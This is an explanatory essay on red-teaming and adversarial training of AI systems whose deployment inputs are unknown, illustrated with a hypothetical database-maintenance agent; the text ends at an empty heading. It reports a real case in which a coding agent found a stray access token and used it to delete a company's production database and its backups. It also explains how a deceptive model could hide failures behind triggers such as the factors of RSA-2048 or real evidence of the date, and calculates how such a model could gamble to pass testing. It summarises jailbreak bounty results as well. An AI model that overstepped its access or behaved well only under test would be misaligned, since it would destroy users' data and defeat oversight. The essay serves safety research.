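# Testing AI systems for catastrophic failures when neither attackers nor defenders know the deployment inputs

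## Red teams, blue teams and the inputs that come after release

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. The vocabulary comes from security exercises. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a red team as a group authorised to imitate a possible adversary's attacks on an organisation, and a blue team as the group that defends against them. A neutral "white team" referees the exercise and helps set its rules.

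AI developers use the same terms with slightly different meanings. Their red team is the people or programs that try to make a model fail before release. Their blue team is the people who train the model and build its defences. Some tests also have a referee, a third party that chooses and keeps the test inputs and scores the result. The results can affect whether a model is released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks that leading developers publish commonly require an analysis of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and red-team findings often inform that analysis.

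In computer security, NIST's blue team typically defends a network in a representative operating context, often a network that people already use. An AI model has no such context before release, because nobody has written most of the inputs it will receive (its deployment inputs) or knows how often each kind will occur (the deployment distribution). Both the red team and the blue team therefore have to guess which inputs to plan for. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" when the inputs used in training or testing differ from those that come later.

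In a hypothetical example, a software firm builds an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use tools as well as write text) to maintain other companies' databases. The agent applies updates, deletes stale records and moves data between servers. It must never destroy the only copy of a company's customer data. The firm develops it on the databases of a few companies that agreed to a trial, but after release it will serve companies that have not yet signed up, whose naming conventions, backup arrangements and half-finished migrations nobody at the firm has seen. The blue team can train on the trial databases and the red team can invent difficult ones, but neither can see the databases the agent will maintain after release.

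Something close to this has happened. Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, says a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to its cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and reports that the deletion took nine seconds. No attacker was involved. According to Crane's account in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent was on a routine task when it hit a credential mismatch, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to run the deletion, with no confirmation prompt. By the time of that report, PocketOS had restored a partial backup, with significant gaps. All of this comes from one side, and Crane has reasons to blame his suppliers,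 but the case is relevant here because the events he describes are so mundane.

### High stakes and low stakes

The firm could tolerate an agent that sometimes indexes a table badly, but not one that sometimes deletes a customer's data. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used this distinction to define a high-stakes setting. Such a setting has an average-case performance metric, which measures how well the system does its intended job, and a notion of catastrophic failure, which must never occur in deployment. The aim is to avoid every catastrophic failure while still doing well on the metric. Without the metric, the problem would be trivial, because an agent could avoid every catastrophic failure by refusing all work.

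The definition assumes that during training, some process can safely recognise a catastrophe in any new example, though it may cost too much to run on every example in deployment. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a developer might pay people to look closely at a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but be unable to do the same for hundreds of millions after release. For the database agent, the overseer could be an engineer who replays a proposed job on a disposable copy of the system and checks what is left afterwards. This is practical during the trial, but not for every job at every customer.

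The firm should have a person approve each deletion where that works. The setting then stops being high-stakes in this sense, because oversight takes little effort. Crane draws a similar lesson from his own case, that safeguards belong in the infrastructure because a model's written instructions do not enforce anything. But data can disappear without a command that looks like a deletion. An agent can overwrite a table, discard an encryption key, or shorten the period for which the system keeps backups so that they expire sooner. A rule broad enough to stop all of these would also send many harmless jobs to a human.

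The assumption that someone can recognise a catastrophe is also open to doubt. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), an early statement of the problem by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, assumes an "oracle" that can judge any record of what an agent observed and did. Christiano thinks a human could be the oracle for weak systems. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human, so he wants the judge to be a team of humans and AI that is together more competent than the system being trained. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, assumes a similar detector and says that nobody currently knows how to build one with all the required properties.

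Christiano sets two conditions for the judge to count something as a catastrophe. The agent must have made a catastrophically bad decision, and its observations must be plausible, so that people have a right to expect the agent to cope with them. Without the first condition, a fire in the data centre would count against the database agent, and no agent could ever count as safe. The second prevents the red team from inventing a world in which every log and backup check is false, and then blaming the agent for believing them.

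In low-stakes settings, according to conference slides by Ziegler and colleagues, no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average-case performance. Developers can then learn from errors as they appear. If the worst single decision does damage ρ, and the system makes k decisions before its developers can retrain it on what went wrong, then a new kind of input can cause at most ρ × k damage before that retraining. If this is small compared with everything at stake, distribution shift only makes the system perform badly for a while, until the developers collect the new data and retrain it. The database agent's clumsy indexing is a low-stakes failure because a customer can complain about a slow query and the developers can improve the next month's version.

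AI systems can still do harm in a low-stakes setting, because retraining corrects only the errors that somebody recognises, and thousands of small changes that nobody understands could add up to something very bad. But developers need to foresee each difficult input only in a high-stakes setting, where ρ alone is already more than anyone will accept and the customer loses its data the first time the system fails.

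### Adversarial training

If the first mistake in deployment is one too many, the obvious remedy is to provoke the mistakes beforehand, where they cost nothing. This is adversarial training, and it runs in a loop:

1. The red team attacks the current model, looking for inputs on which it fails.
2. The overseer labels what the red team has found, to confirm which failures are real.
3. The blue team retrains the model with those examples added, and the red team starts again on the new version.

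Ziegler and colleagues ran three rounds of this on a classifier that screens story continuations for injuries. Any input that made the classifier fail counted as an adversarial example, however little it resembled anything in the training data. Such inputs are called unrestricted adversarial examples. In most research on image recognition, the term "adversarial example" has the narrower meaning of an ordinary picture with a tiny alteration that flips the model's answer.

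Christiano describes a perfect version of the loop, in which the agent runs in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever a run ends in catastrophe, it is added to the training data with a reward of −1 and the process starts again. Since the oracle can judge imaginary episodes as well as real ones, all this can start before the agent has touched a real database. With a competent learner the procedure also ends, because the number of corrections is at most the time the learner needs to find the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. But nobody can run the agent in every possible environment, because the search grows exponentially.

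Christiano replaces the search with a red team, a second model that plays the part of the environment and wins if the agent does something catastrophic. Each win is added to the agent's training data, and the red team trains on both its successes and its failures. Once the red team has failed a set number of times in a row, the agent is deployed. The hope is that if the red team cannot cause a catastrophe, the real world cannot either. Christiano says that the approach has serious problems and that he does not expect it to work on its own. For the database agent, the red team would have to think of the company whose nightly backup has been failing silently since March, and of whatever else is unusual about the next thousand customers.

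The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates adversarial training as effective at making models resist misuse, but notes that robustness problems persist. The Alignment Research Center lists several ways a model can still fail after adversarial training. Users may come across inputs that the red team never considered, or may search for harmful ones with more resources than the red team had. A sufficiently intelligent system might also deliberately behave well when it detects signs of training, so that the difference between test and deployment itself triggers the failure.

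### Two ways past the test

Ziegler and colleagues distinguish two ways a failure can escape testing. The input that causes it may come from a new distribution, because the world has changed or somebody is attacking the system. Or it may come from the same distribution as before but be so rare that it never came up in testing.

People tend to think of the first route, but the second needs nothing unusual to happen at all. Let p be the probability that the system fails catastrophically on an input drawn from the deployment distribution, and let N be the number of inputs it receives. It handles one input safely with probability 1 − p. If the inputs are independent, it handles all N safely with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophic failure is therefore

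1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, which would be excellent for most software, and the agent handles ten million jobs, the expected number of failures is p × N = 10. The chance of no failures is 0.999999 raised to the power of ten million, which is about e^(−10), or 0.000045, so the probability that at least one company loses its data is about 99.995%.

| Jobs handled (N) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
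|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The top row might represent the firm's test and the bottom row its first years in business. Even with the same agent and the same mix of jobs, the test shows no failure 999 times in 1,000, while the business is almost certain to have one. This difference in scale is realistic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

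The formula treats every input alike, but real inputs differ. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability of drawing out the harmful behaviour, since a language model's output varies from one attempt to the next. They multiply the separate chances of safety and subtract the result from one to get the probability of at least one failure: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). With equal probabilities this reduces to the simpler expression. For a given average, unequal probabilities make at least one failure slightly more likely than equal ones do. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. If the agent's failures all cluster at one badly configured customer, ten expected failures might mean ten disasters there and none anywhere else, and the firm has a better chance of escaping entirely than the table suggests.

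To keep the chance of any catastrophe across ten million jobs below 1%, p has to be under about one in a billion. Developers have mostly not committed themselves on whether 1% would be low enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that their frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

Distribution shift makes things worse by changing p. Suppose the one-in-a-million figure is correct for the trial companies, all of which keep their backups on a separate system. Among the new customers, one job in a hundred is for a company that keeps its backups on the same disk as the live data, and the agent fails on one in a thousand of those jobs. The overall failure rate is then about eleven in a million, and the expected number of lost databases over ten million jobs rises from 10 to about 110. A longer test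 on the trial companies would have given the firm a more precise estimate of their failure rate, but not of the rate among the new customers.

Developers could catch some of this by running a small public trial first and testing on the inputs that arrive. Jones and colleagues recommend this as a partial answer to distribution shift, but note that it does not handle changes over time. The trial may also be unrepresentative, because the companies that volunteer to try a database agent are probably the ones with working backups.

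## Who knows what: four kinds of test

Suppose the firm gives its red team all its information about the database agent, including the weights (the numbers set during training), the training data and a description of every safeguard. The red team still does not know how next year's customers will arrange their backups. A customer's engineer who has never seen the weights knows which server holds the only good backup.

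A team can therefore be ignorant of three separate things: the deployment inputs, its opponent's methods, and the internals of the model. Research on attacks has concentrated on methods and internals. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, sorts an attacker's knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training and the defence. It found that information about the model has a disproportionate effect, though knowledge of the training data or process can make up for much of what an attacker loses without it.

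Knowing the opponent's methods helps too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to attack a defence that relies on a hidden prompt. The search succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

Not knowing the deployment inputs rarely comes up in this literature, because the attackers write the inputs themselves. It matters much more when the inputs come from customers' ordinary use of the system.

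### The game

Let f be the blue team's model, and let c(f, x) be the probability that f does something catastrophic when it receives the input x. A deployment distribution D gives each input x a probability D(x). Several distributions could plausibly turn out to be the real one, and together they form a family. The game then runs as follows:

1. A referee picks D from the family and tells nobody. In a real release, nature does the picking.
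2. The blue team trains f.
3. The two teams run rounds of adversarial training on f until the red team has tried B inputs, which is its whole budget.
4. The referee draws inputs from D and runs the final model on them.

The score is the probability of catastrophe on an input drawn from D, which is a sum over all inputs:

p_D(f) = Σ D(x) × c(f, x)

The blue team wants this to be low while f still does its job.

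A team has incomplete knowledge of the deployment inputs when its choices cannot depend on D. It may know the family D belongs to and think some members more likely than others, but it sees neither D nor any input drawn from D before its work ends. The definition does not limit what the red team knows about f. For example, a referee can give the red team the weights without revealing D.

It matters that D comes first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that any procedure that produces inputs without using the defender's model amounts to a distribution over inputs, even if an adversary designed it. The defender can sample from that distribution and train on the samples. If the procedure depends on the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to learn. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) adds that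 a "white-box" attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model, implies that the defender has already moved. An attacker who studies the finished agent is thus playing a different game, in which he picks D last, to suit f.

One run of the game scores f on a single D. To judge f more generally, somebody has to combine its scores across the family, either by taking the worst or by averaging over a prior (a probability for each D). The two methods can disagree. Suppose the firm's new customers will either be ordinary companies or mostly companies halfway through moving their data to a new system, and that the firm puts the chance of the second at 1%. It has two candidate agents, with these failures per million jobs:

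| | Ordinary customers | Customers in mid-migration | Average over the prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 500 | 6 | 500 |
| Agent B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Agent A is more than three times safer on average, but Agent B is 25 times safer in the worst case. Agent B also becomes safer on average if the chance of the migration year exceeds about 3.8%, and the firm probably couldn't tell a 1% chance from a 4% one.

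Averaging the failure rate over the prior can also mislead, because all the jobs come from the same D. In a high-stakes setting, the firm should instead average the chance of at least one catastrophe, since that is what it is trying to avoid. Over 100,000 jobs, Agent A has a 9.5% chance of losing at least one database with ordinary customers and a practically 100% chance with migrating customers. The average over the prior is only about 10.4%, compared with 86% for Agent B. Calculating Agent A's chance from its average failure rate of six in a million would give 45%.

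Worst-case scoring needs no prior, but the score depends entirely on which distributions the family contains. If it contains every conceivable distribution, one of them puts all its weight on the input that f handles worst. Any agent that always fails on even one input then scores 1, no matter how well or badly it handles the rest. Gilmer and colleagues ask for rules under which neither side has a practical strategy that always wins. Christiano's requirement that the inputs be plausible would help by keeping absurd distributions out of the family.

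*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) suggests covering many distributions with a single one that is "wide enough" to give some probability to every input that deployment could bring. If this distribution, Q, gives each input at least α times the probability that D gives it, then p_D(f) is at most p_Q(f) / α. This holds for every D that meets the condition. But if α is one in a thousand, guaranteeing that p_D is below one in a billion requires p_Q to be below one in a trillion, which no one could check by drawing samples.

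### Four cases

Each team either knows the inputs on which the referee will score the model or does not, which gives four kinds of test.

| Who knows the scoring inputs | What the test mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Both teams | Whether the blue team can fix a known list of problems |
| Only the red team | Whether a finished model withstands somebody who chooses the target |
| Only the blue team | Whether the red team can find what the blue team knows is there |
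| Neither team | Whether work done before release carries over to inputs nobody prepared for |

A public benchmark is the clearest example of a test in which both teams know the inputs. Nasr and colleagues describe a model trained to resist prompt injection (instructions that an outsider plants in the material an AI system reads). Attacks from a public benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time, but when the researchers ran a search adapted to the defence, attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The 2% was a fair measure of how the model handled the benchmark's attacks, but a poor guide to how it would handle others.

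Rare failures are hard to find even when the input distribution is known. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports that finding even one failure by random testing can take more resources than all of training. Its guided search needed 198 times fewer samples in one case and 3,100 times fewer in another.

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers fall somewhere between the case where both teams know the inputs and the case where only the red team does. The classifiers screen what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, and Anthropic trains them from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that extract detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, gave red teamers ten target questions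 in advance, described the system's architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Both sides knew the questions, but only the red teamers knew how they would word them.

No submission answered all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it met the safety half of the high-stakes definition at a heavy cost to the other half. Anthropic has since tested several more versions:

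| System | Red-team effort | Universal jailbreaks from participants |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, bug bounty | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | 0 |
| Public demo, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | 1 |
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Single filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 queries | 0 |
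| Production version | 198,000 attempts, about 1,700 hours | 0 |

The demo figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the first paper, and the last four rows come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The rows are not strictly comparable because the systems, questions and rewards changed, but the production version looks like a real improvement. Testers found one serious vulnerability in it, which was not universal, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

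Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore reflects only what its own participants could find. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also accepts new reports at any time after release.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the first bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, because he thought one that worked on only some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a weapons programme needs accurate answers to a long series of questions, so a partial jailbreak would not be enough. That seems reasonable for weapons, but it would be a bad rule for the database agent, where a single mistake is enough to cause a catastrophic failure.

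Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences in a purer example of a test in which only the red team knows the inputs, because each defence was already finished. They used automated methods with large computing budgets and ran a contest with over 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

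Tests in which only the blue team knows the inputs are less common. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommends one in its 2025 guide to AI safety research, to check whether a developer has really removed dangerous knowledge from a model. The blue team knows every fact it tried to remove. The red team gets the model's weights and some of those facts, and tries by any means to make the model recall the rest, which the team has not seen. According to the guide, existing removal methods "utterly fail" such tests. The red team has complete access to the model's internals but does not know the scoring questions, so the two sorts of ignorance can occur separately in practice.

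No standard benchmark fully hides the inputs from both teams. Some contests come close by withholding their scoring inputs until the end, and theorists have studied an idealised game in which the harmful input is drawn at random.

### The argument for keeping both teams ignorant

Release itself seems to be a case in which neither team knows. The argument for copying that in a test has four premises:

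1. While the teams are at work, nobody has the inputs that the model will meet after release.
2. The developers must decide whether to release the model before those inputs arrive, and in a high-stakes setting a later repair comes too late for the first failure.
3. Most of the inputs come from people who are not trying to make the model fail, so D does not depend on f.
4. A test predicts performance after release only if the teams know no more about the scoring inputs than they will know about the real ones.

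If all four hold, the referee should withhold the scoring inputs from both teams.

The claim that nobody knows the deployment inputs is strongest for new products. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* expects future systems to be deployed in varied and sometimes high-stakes environments "under circumstances we cannot anticipate". But a company with an existing product knows a lot about its users. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system in the background on a month of real traffic before reporting its refusal rate. A month of traffic is enough to measure refusals that happen once in 2,000 queries, but far too little to measure a catastrophe that happens once in a billion. So the inputs that teams don't know are mostly the rare ones, which are the ones that matter here.

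Whether repair comes too late depends on the catastrophe. Anthropic notes that in real use, unlike in its demo, it could update the defence and watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. This could interrupt someone who needs answers to a long series of questions, but it would not protect the first customer whose database the agent deletes.

Open Philanthropy usefully distinguishes safety, which concerns violations that arise when nobody is trying to cause them, from security, which concerns whether an adversary can cause them. PocketOS lost its data without any attacker. The premise that nobody is trying to cause a violation does not hold for products that attract attackers.

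The red and blue teams need equal information because a blue team that has seen the scoring inputs can train on them. If only the red team has seen them, one round of adversarial training passes information about them to the blue team. In both cases the measured failure rate will probably be lower than the rate after release. A test in which only the red team knows the inputs avoids this bias only if the blue team has stopped work, as it had in the attacks on the twelve defences.

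The weakest point in the argument is the referee, who cannot predict the deployment inputs either. A referee who invents the withheld inputs may just be a third party making the same guesses. Open Philanthropy suggests looking through inputs that a model received in a real setting without adversaries, which is better than inventing them, but those inputs still come from the past. The test also measures performance on only one D, and a model that does well on it may do badly on another member of the family. Still, a test on inputs that neither team chose or saw can show whether the teams' preparations extend beyond their own guesses, which a test on inputs they had already seen cannot.

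### The informed attacker

People who work in computer security may find this approach much too lenient, because they normally assume that the attacker knows how the system works, has plenty of computing power and moves last. Nasr and colleagues trace this assumption to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, and argue that a defence's robustness should be judged against the strongest possible attacker. On this view, withholding information from the red team only makes the blue team's defence look stronger than it is. Testing with a fully informed red team errs on the side of caution. If that team cannot break the model, ordinary customers are unlikely to do so by accident, and if it can, the firm has learned something it needed to know.

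In the game, the worst score across a family is at least as high as the score on any D within it. The results for the twelve defences show how misleading a test can be when the attacker is weak. The objection also shows that there is no good reason to hide the model's weights or safeguards from the red team, and the argument for a sealed D never required hiding them.

But the inequality concerns the true worst case, which a red team may not find. The two-stage filter had universal jailbreaks throughout its bounty, and the participants missed them. An informed red team that finds no failures has therefore not put an upper limit on the risk. Nasr and colleagues accept that an evaluation can at most fail to prove a defence broken.

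Telling the red team the target also changes what the test measures. A red team given ten questions works only on those ten, so the test measures how well the model resists attacks on a known target, not whether the search before release covered what came later. If the firm gave its red team the system layouts of its first hundred customers, the red team would examine those layouts carefully and the blue team would fix the problems the red team found. Later customers would benefit only as far as those fixes generalised to their own layouts.

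Some evidence suggests that the choice of target matters a lot. In the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty, only four submissions got a substantial answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues list the preset questions and the chatbot setting as limitations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 rewordings of harmful queries, in which rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If rewording a question can make this much difference, a good result on a short list of questions is weak evidence about questions not on the list.

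Caution also has a practical drawback. All twelve defences failed against adaptive attackers, which is a good reason not to rely on any of them against such attackers. But this result doesn't help a firm choose the defence that would allow the fewest accidental database deletions.

### Attacks and accidents

Which side is right depends on where the dangerous inputs come from. Let m be the share of jobs that carry a deliberate attack, let a be the chance that an attack succeeds, and let q be the failure rate on all other jobs. The overall failure rate is

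p = (1 − m) × q + m × a.

Suppose q is one in a billion, one job in a million carries an attack, and half of the attacks succeed. Over ten million jobs, the firm should expect to lose 0.01 databases to accidents and five to attacks. A test that used only honest customers' inputs would miss nearly all of this risk, however carefully the referee sealed it. An input that comes up by chance once in a billion jobs can come up every day once an attacker knows about it. So the security view is right for malicious users, and the red team should know as much as the attackers might.

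If nobody hostile can reach the agent, m is zero and only q matters. An informed attacker's success rate is then nearly useless, because it does not show how often an honest customer would enter the same input by accident. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the similar point about a model's outputs that finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. For accidents, the sealed test measures the right thing, provided the referee's inputs are good.

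Few products face only benign or only adversarial inputs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) advises that safety-critical applications account for both kinds of behaviour, since ordinary users also expose edge cases. An attacker could reach the database agent even though only the customer's own staff can give it jobs, because it reads the records it maintains, and strangers typed some of them into web forms. The firm probably needs an informed red team to test for planted instructions and a sealed test for the strange backups, and it should report the two results separately.

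A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test fits neither description, because no malicious user is involved and the failures are not accidents. A sealed D would help only if the model could not tell the referee's inputs from deployment inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* proposes its "wide enough" distribution partly for this case, so that the test would give some weight to every input that the model might mistake for deployment.

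## What a red team would have to find before release

In Christiano's version of adversarial training, the red team should be "better than nature" at producing problematic inputs. Nature here means whatever produces the inputs after release, including customers, their staff and accidents. If a future customer would expose a weakness in the database agent, the red team should expose it before release.

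The standard is attractive when nobody knows the deployment inputs, because the red team doesn't have to predict them. Suppose the agent corrupts a backup if the clocks go back while it is copying, and a customer in Lisbon will run into this one night in October. The red team doesn't need to know about this customer. It only has to try a clock change during a backup, and the blue team can then fix the weakness for everybody.

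A red team that is only as likely to find a failure as deployment is to cause it would not be good enough. Let r be the chance that the red team finds a particular kind of failure before release, and d the chance that deployment causes it. If the blue team fixes everything the red team finds, and r and d are independent, the failure gets past the red team and later happens with probability (1 − r) × d. If r and d are both 50%, that is 25%. To get this below 1% with d still at 50%, the red team would need a better than 98% chance of finding the failure. The agent may also have many other weaknesses.

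Deployment also gives failures more chances to appear than red teaming does. Christiano illustrates this by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A red team that searches for 12 days then finds about 20 failures, while a thousand copies of the agent running for the same 12 days would encounter about 30. The real numbers could be quite different, but he thinks deployment will inevitably expose many types of failure that developers cannot find.

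The proposal works only if the red team can generate every kind of input that matters, someone can recognise the failures, and training on the failures found also removes the ones not found. The database agent's failures are fairly easy to recognise, since an engineer can check whether the data is still there. The other two conditions are less likely to hold.

### Inputs that nobody can produce yet

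RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, published as part of a factoring challenge. Nobody knows the primes, but anyone who had them could check them with a single multiplication. Christiano imagines a model that behaves badly when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and behaves well otherwise. Even a red team that had the weights and understood this rule perfectly could not make the model fail without factoring the number. After release, somebody may eventually factor it and publish the factors, which will then appear in the model's input and trigger the failure.

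Adversarial training cannot remove this rule, however long it runs. A safe model that lacks the rule but is otherwise identical would give the same outputs on every input that anybody can produce before release. Tests based only on outputs would therefore give both models the same score, and training based only on outputs would give them the same corrections.

The example is contrived, but in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger points out that the same problem arises in many cases, whenever a certain kind of input is easier to recognise than to produce. A more ordinary example is the date, which is a good clue to whether a model is still in training. A red team can type "2030" into a prompt, so it could catch a model that relies on the stated year. It would have more trouble catching a model that looks for real evidence of the year, such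 as news of events that have not happened yet.

The database agent could come across something similar in a software update. Vendors often sign their updates with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Suppose the agent installs only signed updates, and will mishandle a storage format that the vendor introduces in 2029. The red team cannot forge a signed update from 2029. The team could switch off the signature check in a copy of the agent and give that copy an invented update, but they would first have to realise that the check mattered, and then guess the format.

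A model could acquire such a weakness by accident, because training neither rewards nor penalises what it does on inputs that never come up. It could also deliberately behave well in training and fail afterwards. Daniel Ziegler, an author of the high-stakes reliability paper, warns in episode 17 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that even a perfect training signal would not rule this out. Such a model, which Hubinger calls deceptive, has a reason to look for signs that it has left training, and the best signs are those that a red team cannot fake.

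Taking away every such sign would help less than one might hope, because a deceptive model could gamble. Suppose it faces n jobs in testing and m in deployment, cannot tell them apart, and behaves well on each job with probability q. It gets through the test and then misbehaves at least once with probability

q^n × (1 − q^m).

This is largest when q^m = n / (m + n), which makes the chance of at least one misbehaviour in deployment m / (m + n), the figure Hubinger gives. With 10,000 test jobs and ten million jobs after release, the model would misbehave about 0.7 times per million jobs. It would have a 99.3% chance of passing the test and a 99.9% chance of causing at least one catastrophe later. The calculation assumes that the model's only goal is to misbehave at least once after release, and real systems may be nothing like this.

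### Describing an input without producing it

Christiano wrote in *Learning with catastrophes* that it seemed possible to combine a red team with other techniques. One of his suggestions is to make the red team's job easier by asking it to describe a dangerous input instead of producing one. This is called relaxed adversarial training, and the description is called a pseudo-input. For example, anyone can write "a job that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. The overseer then has no input to run the agent on, so they have to examine the agent itself to work out what it would do with such a job.

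Hubinger, who did this research at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, turned the idea into a penalty that a developer could use in training. Let α be a description, and let α(x) mean that the input x fits it. The procedure is as follows:

1. The red team examines the model and proposes a description α.
2. The overseer estimates how likely an input in deployment is to fit α.
3. The overseer estimates how likely the model is to fail catastrophically on an input that does fit.
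4. Training penalises the model by the product of the two estimates.

With x drawn from the deployment distribution D, the penalty is

P(α(x)) × P(catastrophe | α(x)).

Customers with backups on the same disk as the live data supplied one job in a hundred, and the agent failed on one in a thousand of those jobs, so the penalty for this description is the product of the two rates, one in 100,000. The true product cannot exceed the overall failure rate p_D(f), because it includes only the catastrophes that fit the description, and it equals that rate if every catastrophe fits. The red team therefore looks for the description with the largest product.

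The probabilities also limit the effect of absurd descriptions. Christiano set two conditions for pseudo-inputs: the agent must be able to behave acceptably on all of them without too much difficulty, and the red team must be able to find one easily on which the agent fails, if any exist. He therefore wanted to allow descriptions like "an input that contains X" but not "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", since no agent could be safe against that. In Hubinger's version, the red team can propose almost anything, and an outlandish description results in only a small penalty because the overseer thinks it unlikely to come up.

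This makes the overseer's job hard. In the extreme case, the red team could propose "an input on which the model fails", which is accurate but leaves all the work to the overseer. Hubinger's overseer is an "amplified" version of the model, meaning the model with extra help, including from humans at least in the early stages. It should know everything the model knows, so it may be able to spot any condition the model could check for. But an overseer built from a deceptive model may be deceptive too. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that the developers still trust, and checking often enough that the model cannot gain the ability to fool the overseer between checks.

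The overseer also needs a good idea of the deployment distribution, which nobody has. Hubinger thinks this problem is less serious than it looks, because the overseer can be quite unsure about most descriptions as long as its combined risk estimate can still fall low enough. Suppose it cannot rule out that one job in a thousand will involve a storage arrangement nobody has seen before. To keep the risk from that description below one in a billion, it must be confident that the agent fails on fewer than one in a million such jobs. It has no examples to test, so it would have to get that confidence from understanding how the agent handles unfamiliar storage in general.

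For this reason Hubinger treats transparency, the ability to understand a model from the inside, as the core problem. His most demanding condition is that developers can find a good model and the overseer can verify that it is good. Making the overseer suspicious of a bad model is easier, because an overseer that starts out uncertain will stay uncertain about anything it cannot understand. He thinks the approach is unlikely to work if no adequate transparency method exists.

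Christiano argues that inspecting a model's internals might succeed where testing fails. If a model does harm that takes real ability, it must be using abilities it developed in training, and training could only have shaped those abilities if they did something on the training inputs. An overseer could therefore look for the dangerous machinery while the model handles ordinary jobs, without waiting for the job that sets it off. This seems right, though it helps less with plain mistakes such as the mishandled storage format. Christiano also warns against training away whatever the overseer finds, because many rounds of this might remove only the failures that people can understand. He thinks developers who are at all unsure of their methods should treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

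The same tools have a more modest use. Anthropic suggests that understanding a model's cognition could help red teams find concerning behaviour faster. They would still have to produce an input that triggers it, but would have a better idea of where to look.

### Estimating the risk from the model's internals

The Alignment Research Center expects its work to supply some of the relaxations that Hubinger's scheme needs. It proposes treating the red team as a process that generates inputs at random, and estimating the probability that this process produces an input that causes a catastrophic failure. Even if the process almost never produces such an input, it may be possible to calculate that probability without waiting for one to appear.

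In the Center's example, a detector counts an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. Suppose researchers find, for each respect, a feature inside the model that makes the action extreme in that way, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), which is too small to measure by sampling. But if the features always switched on together, the probability would be one in a hundred, so researchers would have to know how the features are connected as well as how often each one is active.

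A more general method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network. A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (the activations) into another. The researchers start with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the inputs. After each layer, they calculate the mean and spread of the activations and replace the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and spread. With the catastrophe detector added as the last part of the network, the final distribution gives an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. This estimate covers inputs that nobody has written down, but the Gaussians are approximations, and rare catastrophes depend on the extremes, where a good approximation to typical behaviour may be badly wrong.

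When the Center described these methods, they had not beaten importance sampling in its experiments. That older technique samples dangerous inputs more often than they naturally occur, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. The Center remains optimistic, partly because an estimate can be useful without being accurate. It argues that a deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for real deployment, which gives it a much higher chance of catastrophe than a benign model, even if both chances are too small for a red team to notice.

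### Disturbing the model's internal state

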